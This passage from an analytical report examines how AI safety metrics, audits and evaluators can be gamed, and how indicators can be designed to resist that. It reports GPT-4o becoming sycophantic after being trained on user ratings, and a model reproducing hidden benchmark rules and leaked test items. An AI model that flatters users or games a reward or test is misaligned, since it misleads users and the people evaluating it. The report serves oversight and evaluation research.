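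Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, they can't measure how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill has a reason to make up the results. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant and the fee rose by only about 21,000.

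The researchers caution that the result may not apply elsewhere. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, under either system. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder that day. An AI company that knows when its auditor will run a test could similarly prepare for it.

### The White House audit commitments

Six companies have promised to bring in outside auditors for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX is now listed in its place) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, in September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls to monitor its most capable models, an internal team to check those controls, and an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether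 they work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, December 2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. The table compares these commitments with the two systems in Gujarat.

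| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The AI company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a flat rate | No common pool, so presumably the AI company |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, seldom | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings | Nobody named |
| What the auditor assesses | Pollution against legal limits | Pollution against legal limits | Whether the company's own controls work |
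| Who acts on the report | A regulator that can close the plant | A regulator that can close the plant | A committee of the company's board |

The accord's arrangements for choosing and paying auditors resemble those of the system that produced false passes in 29% of cases, and the accord is weaker in other ways. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing the commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they expected penalties. An AI company's directors may act on an unfavorable report, but they also answer to shareholders who want the product released.

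The deadlines are also in an odd order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably use. The company writes those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with weak controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that signs a contract on 31 December has met the commitment even if the auditor has tested nothing, much as a form can count as a completed assessment at the insurer.

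Auditors have noticed the gaps. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different rigour. Another auditor's commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers' firms could gain from rules that favour established auditors, but audit prices in Gujarat suggest that undercutting is a real danger.

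Anthropic has gone further than the accord in some respects. It pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Gujarat used pooled funding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which could partly replace the repeat readings if two evaluators examine the same thing.

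Under the letter's conditions, a company could still choose its evaluators. A flat fee removes the reward for a favourable report this year, but an evaluator who wants another contract next year still has a reason to please the company. Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. Few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Without a settled method, a second auditor who gets a different result can't easily show that the first one was wrong.

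The commitments still have some value, because until now these companies have mostly evaluated their own models, and even an auditor they chose may find something they missed. An auditor whose name is on the report also has a reason to be careful. But a customer such as the insurer shouldn't treat "externally audited" as a measurement of risk. It would need to know who did the work, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. The developer's auditor is also unlikely to have tested how the insurer connected the model to its payment system.

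### What independence costs

The main drawback of using outside testers is that they know less about the system than the product team does. An outside tester who spends two weeks with the claims agent may never learn that it handles scanned invoices differently from typed ones, which every engineer on the team knows. The tester will then report a low attack success rate in good faith. Outsiders also rely on insiders to show them where to look, and engineers who expect a bad report to stop their launch may answer only the questions they are asked.

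Closer access can reduce this problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, partly to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

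People who work alongside a company's staff learn more about its systems, but they also make friends there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and social ties don't prove bias. Still, Gyges is right that the rules for financial auditors would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest. Rotating evaluators every few years, as Gujarat required, would weaken the ties, but each new team would have to learn the systems again.

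Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything, so the insurer might have to pay for both. Independent work costs more in any case. Gujarat's new system paid auditors nearly twice the usual fee, although the cheaper audits were often worth very little.

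A poor outside audit may be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. If the insurer's executives stop asking questions because an auditor has signed the report, the audit has made the company less careful.

The insurer needs an outsider for only some of its numbers. Its product engineers could keep testing the claims agent every day, as long as they use the results to fix it and don't supply the figure on the dashboard. The central safety team could produce that figure with help from an engineer who knows the agent but isn't responsible for its launch. The board's audit committee could then choose an outside tester, pay the fee from its own budget and have the tester repeat a random fifth of the safety team's tests without warning.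 If someone on the safety team had falsified ten results, each with a 20% chance of being retested, the chance that at least one would be retested is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The outsider would need much less knowledge of the agent to repeat those tests than to design new ones, but would also miss any problems the tests weren't designed to find.

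## Documented cases in companies that build or deploy AI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after the update did well in testing. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which no test before the launch had measured. OpenAI then published an account of what its tests had found and why it had released the update.

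That account, leaked documents from Meta and published audits of hiring software in New York are all closer to an AI risk dashboard than ambulance times are. None of them is a controlled study comparing teams that reported a number with similar teams that didn't, so they can show how a figure misled people but not how often that happens.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI gives the model prompts, scores the replies using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Each signal has a weight, so the total closely resembles a weighted score on a dashboard.

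The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

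OpenAI had four kinds of check before a launch.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failures |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
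| A/B test | A small group of users tries the new version, and staff compare ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's managers had good numbers for an update, but a few colleagues were uneasy about it. They launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call".

The A/B test was probably a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the results it examines in such tests, and it had just trained the model to score well on those ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would be likely to pass, though OpenAI doesn't make this point. The test also covered usage and side-by-side preferences, but flattery could improve those too.

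OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had made that work part of the launch process. The hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style. The company did test for hallucinations (made-up facts) and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. The insurer would be doing the same if it added a metric to its dashboard without a threshold.

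OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see from ordinary use that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. This gives testers' doubts some weight, but the commitment will be hard to apply because experienced testers may feel uneasy about many updates, including good ones, and managers under pressure to launch will still have to decide which doubts to act on.

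OpenAI's account is good evidence about the decision, because the company had little reason to invent warnings that it overruled. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report test scores or how many testers had doubts. A company may also prefer to blame a missing test rather than its own eagerness to launch.

### Facebook's 97%

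In October 2021, Facebook claimed that its AI found more than 97% of the hate speech the company removed. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of all hate speech that the AI found. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* in effect made this mistake when it reported that AI removes more than 97% of content deemed hateful or dangerous.

Facebook's own staff had much lower estimates of how much of all rule-breaking content the company removed. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of rule-breaking hate speech. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term. In March 2021, another team put the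 figure at 3–5%. It estimated 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

Both sets of numbers could be accurate, because Facebook's public figure was

AI's share of removals = posts removed after AI found them ÷ all posts removed.

This calculation leaves out hate speech that nobody removes. The share can also rise because the company handles fewer complaints. The Journal reported that in 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The invented figures below show the effect on a platform with 10,000 hateful posts.

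| | Removed after AI found them | Removed after complaints | AI's share of removals | Share of all hateful posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 400 | 100 | 80% | 5.0% |
| After the change | 400 | 12 | 97% | 4.1% |

The published figure improves by 17 points, even though the AI performs exactly as before and more hate speech stays up. The insurer could improve its figure in the same way if it reported the share of known flaws that its own testers found, and then made it harder for customers to report flaws.

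Facebook replied within hours that removal was only one of its methods, and pointed to prevalence, the share of content views that are views of hate speech. When its systems rate a post as probably hateful, but not with enough confidence to delete it, they show it to fewer people, which lowers prevalence without removing anything. PhoneArena gives Facebook's figure as 5 views in 10,000, and Facebook reported that prevalence had fallen by almost half in nine months.

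That is a reasonable defence, because prevalence is closer to what users experience than either the 97% or the 3–5%. But prevalence is an average, so it doesn't show who sees the hate speech. At Facebook's rate, a billion views would include 500,000 views of hate speech, and most of those might be by the people it attacks.

The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook's staff believed, though the figures in them were estimates. They are weaker evidence that the company planned to inflate the public number, since it may have cut reviewers' time mainly to save money. In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced that it would generally wait for a user to complain before acting on less severe violations. AI's share of removals could fall after such a change even if the systems detected hate speech as well as before.

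### Meta's targets for scam advertising

A larger set of documents concerns the software Meta uses to screen advertisers. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the two reporters' prize-winning articles from late 2025, which draw on four years of internal material. The software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. It charges other suspected fraudsters more for ads, a policy staff called "penalty bids".

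In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Executives then set targets to cut this share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% a year later and 5.8% in 2027. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the original estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it.

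Scam ads' share of revenue is an awkward measure of harm, especially alongside penalty bids. Suppose a fraudster buys 100 ads at $10 each, but only 80 when the price rises to $12. Users see 20% fewer scam ads, but Meta's revenue from them falls by only 4%, from $1,000 to $960. The measure can also overstate progress, because the share falls when honest advertisers spend more, even if users see as many scam ads as before.

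According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers also could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it was a limit, the team could contribute only a small part of the 2.8-percentage-point cut planned for 2025. The figure did have one legitimate purpose, since it also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake.

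Meta's rules determined what counted as a scam. Police in Singapore gave the company 146 examples, and its staff found that only 23% broke the rules. They wrote that the rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so a count of violations would have left out about 112 examples.

### When accurate figures don't lead to action

Meta's staff often measured banned advertising well and reported it to people who could act. They found that about 19% of the company's revenue from advertisers in China, more than $3 billion a year, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

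An internal document linked the pause to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Stone replied that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The documents establish the order of events and the change in the figures, but not what Zuckerberg asked for.

In February 2025, managers also stopped trying to make ads from China as clean as ads from elsewhere, and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this let Meta concentrate on the highest-risk harms worldwide. But a status colour based on the new goal could have stayed green even if nothing improved.

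After Meta resumed verifying new Chinese ad agencies, it found that half of these agencies' advertising, which was worth $240 million a year, broke its safety rules. Staff built a dashboard to track the agencies and met weekly to deal with the worst. According to Stone, Meta stopped verifying new agencies again in late 2024 because of the misconduct. The figures seem to have contributed to that decision, although the first count might have been enough to prompt it.

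Staff were more hesitant to confront Meta's largest partners. In May 2025 they identified 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts that had special protection because they belonged to big Chinese agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said it wouldn't because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to check that colleagues in charge of ad growth didn't object. Stone said that these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

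Another employee started a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most complaints from users. Colleagues praised it, but when Reuters checked five accounts from one report more than six months later, two were still active. Meta removed them after the reporters asked about them. Like the private reports that Wisconsin hospitals received about their own quality, the weekly report was read but had few consequences.

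In public, Meta cited a different figure. Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. This may reflect real progress, and he said that tests of penalty bids also showed fewer reports. But people may also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters' messages and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them, a share staff hoped to reduce to 75%. In one case, a hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down, and by then at least five people she knew had lost money. These reports concerned messages and a stolen account, not ads, so they don't prove that the 58% figure is misleading, but they show why a fall in complaints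 should be checked against a second source.

Horwitz also tested whether he could break Meta's ad rules. He placed ads promising a return of 10% a week, using agencies he had told about his plan to run banned ads, and more than 20,000 people saw them. One small test can't confirm Meta's internal estimates, but it doesn't depend on the selection of documents, which Stone says gives a distorted view. In December 2025, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta and went further than the documents by alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud. Meta strongly disputes this.

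### Cleaning up what regulators search for

Regulators can't see Meta's internal figures, so some make their own. In 2024, Japanese officials were looking for scam ads in the Ad Library, Meta's public, searchable database. Meta's staff feared that Japan would make the company verify every advertiser's identity. They worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scams, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. Within a few months, they went four days without finding any.

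Staff called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and wrote that they wanted to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A prominent Japanese legislator told an interviewer that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan didn't impose the requirement, though nobody has shown that the clean-up was the reason.

Stone said there was nothing misleading about the work, because Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did protect some users. He also argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, which is true, but the drop in the library is a poor guide to how many fewer. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads and the officials' usual searches find 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the officials' count falls by 100% while the number of scam ads falls by 5%. The searches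 were a rough sample only while Meta didn't know what the officials would type.

Meta extended the method to other countries. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters article, quotes a document about a "vast keyword list by country" that was "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also changed the library so that searches show only active ads by default, which hides scams it has already blocked. It also had its systems recheck any ad that appeared in a search, which catches some frauds that the first check missed, but only among the ads that people's searches return.

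Taiwan required Meta to verify all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profits there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment-scam ads have since fallen by 96%. Meta's own tests in markets with mandatory verification found that scam ads immediately fell by up to 29%. The two figures aren't comparable, because the ministry's covers only investment scams, over a longer period in which the ministry also introduced other measures, such as its own system for scanning ads.

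Neither figure covers other countries. Many fraudsters target several countries with the same ad, and when Taiwan's rules blocked an ad there, Meta's algorithms showed it more often in the others. Staff noted that the revenue moved to those countries too, and that "this would go for harm as well". An executive who looked only at Taiwan's results would overestimate how much safer Meta's users had become. The insurer could make the same mistake if it tightened the claims agent's checks on car insurance and fraudsters started filing home-insurance claims.

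### New York's audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use such a tool unless they have made sure it was audited and they have given the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

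The main result is an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects.

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply.

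Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 51% of a decision on the tool's score and 49% on an interview must publish an audit, but it can treat the same software as outside the law if it swaps the two weights.

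*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit. The researchers wrote to the employers and received 26 replies, 23 of which said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in the city.

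Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these numbers, because an employer with no published audit might use no algorithm, might have decided that its algorithm doesn't count, or might be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Their sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may differ, but not knowing how many employers the law covers would be a problem in any sample. The insurer's assessment coverage would have the same flaw if each department decided which of its tools counted as AI.

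Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But people who work in the auditing industry said in interviews for a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then chose not to publish the results. If half of 100 audited tools had a ratio below 0.8, and employers published all 50 good audits but only one bad one, the public would see a failure rate of about 2%.

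The evidence for such selection is testimony from auditors, and the researchers stress that they can't prove it from their own data. They know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the employer may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a plausible motive to withhold a bad audit, because it could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while an employer that fails to publish is fined at most $1,500 a day for each violation. The audits also omitted 20% of ratios because the groups were too small. The city allows this to avoid unreliable results, but most of the missing ratios were for indigenous people.

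The city's enforcement figures had similar gaps. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

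The department relied mainly on complaints to find offenders and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

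In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because an agency that loses most of its complaints will have little evidence of non-compliance even if it is widespread. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of published audits. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

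The department may now be stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises employers to list the hiring tools they use before the department asks. More employers may publish audits as a result, but unless the city changes its definition, a company can still avoid the requirement by giving its software slightly less weight than the interview.

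## Indicator designs that are harder to manipulate

New York employers can avoid the city's audit rule because they know exactly what it covers. Meta's staff knew which searches Japanese officials were running, and ambulance trusts knew that the response-time limit was eight minutes. Some indicator designs hide such details until people can no longer exploit them. Others add a second measurement that tends to get worse when someone takes a shortcut on the first. Hardly anyone has tried these designs on AI safety teams. The evidence comes mostly from machine learning, social media companies and economic theory, so applying it to the insurer is again an inference.

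### Fresh tests for a frozen system

Engineers can't tune a system to pass a test that nobody has written yet. The insurer could therefore freeze a release by recording the model version, instructions and filters and allowing no more changes. Testers would then write new prompts and run them once. This is a held-out test, whose material stays hidden from the people and models being tested until the testers use it. Engineers can practise on the prompts afterwards, but the testers never use them for the dashboard again.

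*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, does something similar on a large scale. MLCommons commissioned prompts from three main suppliers and drew two sets at random from the same pool, 12,000 for practice and 12,000 for official grading. Developers can ask for the whole practice set, but the official set is confidential. If a model does much better on the practice prompts, it has probably learned those specific prompts. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for the same effect. The insurer wouldn't learn much about its claims agent from the benchmark, because it covers only single text messages to chatbots and doesn't simulate expert attackers.

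Tests need renewing because they leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public coding test, along with their reference answers and a spelling mistake. Its average score across 20 benchmarks was 85, the highest of the four models compared, but it fell to 69, the lowest, when leaked items earned no credit.

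The same researchers tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on harmonising a tune in the style of Bach. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it included the permitted range of notes for all four voices, which appeared only in the hidden test. In normal work, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. These counts are weaker evidence than the copied problems, because they came from an automatic judge and a better model may be better at guessing what a test will check. Small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks also lowered Kimi's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%, though some of the changed tasks may have been harder.

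Fresh prompts take time to write, and a new set may be harder or easier than the last. The insurer can check for a difference in difficulty by running the previous release on the new prompts too. If that release had a 2% attack success rate on last quarter's prompts and has 4% on the new ones, a new release that scores 2% on the new prompts is probably an improvement, even though the dashboard shows 2% for both quarters.

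The insurer can't prevent every leak, because every prompt it sends to a vendor's model passes through the vendor's computers. It should treat a prompt as public after one use unless the contract forbids the vendor from keeping it. Secrecy also doesn't help if the model can distinguish tests from normal use.

### Reusing a held-out test

Writing 500 new prompts for every small change would be expensive, so engineers will want to reuse a held-out set. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to hold some items back, but they warn that repeated use effectively contaminates a test even when developers act in good faith. Developers keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those changes improve results only on the items in that set.

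Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the records for training and held out the other half. A simulated analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined them. The combination appeared more than 63% accurate on the held-out half.

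Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a prediction rule, and the program measures its accuracy on both halves.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the practice result. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
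4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering and the analyst needs new held-out data.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data, and its accuracy estimates were off by at most about 4 points. Analysts can ask very many questions with it because most answers reveal almost nothing about the held-out data.

The insurer couldn't use Thresholdout directly. With a threshold of 4 points, it would treat attack success rates of 2% and 5% as the same. The paper's theorem would require more than five million held-out prompts to guarantee 100 answers to within 5 points with 95% confidence, though Dwork and colleagues don't intend the theorem's values for direct use. The theorem also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real attacks.

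A simpler method from the same paper is more practical. The testers tell the engineers only whether a version passed, and they stop answering after a set number of failures. Suppose a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a badly misleading result for a version chosen in advance. Ten pass-or-fail answers can form 1,024 sequences, and the engineers might build a different version after each, so in the worst case the chance rises to about 10%. If the testers allow at most one failure in the ten, only 11 sequences are possible, and the chance is at most 11 in 10,000, or about 0.1%. The limit also stops a team from submitting slightly different versions until one passes by luck.

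### Drawing measures at random

Bevan and Hood argue that an authority almost invites managers to game a target if it specifies in advance exactly what the target is and how it will be measured. They propose that the authority disclose the measurement process but reveal the specifics only afterwards. Similarly, drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on or what speed triggers it.

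One example is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of death records would have identified him in 1988. But if Shipman had known the threshold for an investigation, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

The insurer could publish a pool of eight safety topics, such as data leaks, forged photographs and excessive permissions, and draw two for examination after each quarter ends. A team that neglected one topic would have a 25% chance of being examined on it each quarter, and a 68% chance over a year.

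Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when such uncertainty helps. They extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model by assuming that the employee knows which of two tasks is easier and the employer doesn't. The employer wants a balance between the tasks, but can't get every employee to work on both with published linear bonus formulas, even by offering a choice of formulas. The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and pick one at random, so that the employee works without knowing which applies.

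Suppose an engineer can earn $1,100 by working only on data leaks or $1,000 by working only on forged photographs, and a coin toss decides which topic counts. If she works only on data leaks, she gets $1,100 or nothing, for an average of $550. If she divides her time equally, she gets $550 or $500, for an average of $525. An engineer who dislikes risk will probably give up an average of $25 to avoid getting nothing, but one who doesn't mind risk will still ignore forged photographs.

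The employer has to pay people more to accept uncertainty about the formula. Ederer and colleagues find that the extra pay is worthwhile when employees dislike risk, only slightly prefer one task to the other, and work for an employer who badly needs both done. Precise measurement also helps. A published formula is better if the employer already knows which task the employee finds easier, or if neglecting one task does little harm. With many tasks, the employer can save on monitoring by rewarding only a random few.

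A safety team meets some of these conditions. Its engineers know better than the executives which work is easy, and a fraudster needs only one neglected weakness. But the paper's result is mathematical, and the paper doesn't test it on real employees.

Employees could object that secret metrics are unfair because they judge people by criteria they couldn't see. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts much of this objection. Secret metrics reduce trust, insiders may leak them in return for a favour, and people gradually work them out by noticing what earns rewards. Drawing at random from a published pool largely avoids these problems, because everyone knows the topics, the definitions and the odds. Still, two equally careful teams can get different results by luck, so the insurer shouldn't attach a large bonus to one draw.

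Bevan and Hood would also send inspectors on random visits to talk with staff. They cite research on nursing homes in the US and Australia, where inspectors nearly always received a useful tip from an employee. An inspector who asked the insurer's engineers what they had stopped doing might learn about the abandoned search for new attacks, which isn't recorded in any ticket. Bevan and Hood expect these visits to reduce gaming but not end it. The Gujarat experiment, which included unannounced checks, gives their view some support.

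### Estimating harm from a random sample of live use

An incident count includes only harm that someone noticed and reported. A company can avoid this limitation by checking a random sample of everything its AI did. Social media companies estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, in much the same way. Facebook labels a sample of what users saw, whether or not anyone complained, and compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air (Facebook, 2019). Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the 97% figure for its AI "doesn’t tell us what we are missing".

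*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has measured the prevalence of violating content daily for over a year. Violations are rare, so a plain random sample consists almost entirely of harmless content. Pinterest therefore samples items with high risk scores more often, then gives each a smaller weight in the estimate to compensate. In three policy areas, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

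The same method would work for wrong payments at the insurer. Suppose the claims agent decides 10,000 claims a quarter and pays 50 of them wrongly, including 40 of the 1,000 claims that a simple risk score ranks highest. A plain random sample of 400 claims would contain two wrong payments on average. If reviewers check 200 of the riskiest 1,000 claims and 200 of the other 9,000, they will find about eight. To estimate the total, they count each wrong payment in the riskier sample as 5 and each one in the other sample as 45. The estimate is still right on average, and its typical error falls from about 35 wrong payments to about 24.

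At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which supports the suspicion that falling complaints are a poor guide to harm. A language model does most of the labelling at about 5% of the cost of human review, and people check a random sample of its work. Its accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers'. Dobi and colleagues work for Pinterest, which keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential. They didn't test whether staff could game the measure.

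YouTube publishes a similar figure for its videos. Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) reports that the statistician Arnold Barnett judged the method "thoroughly sensible" in a review paid for by Google, which owns YouTube.

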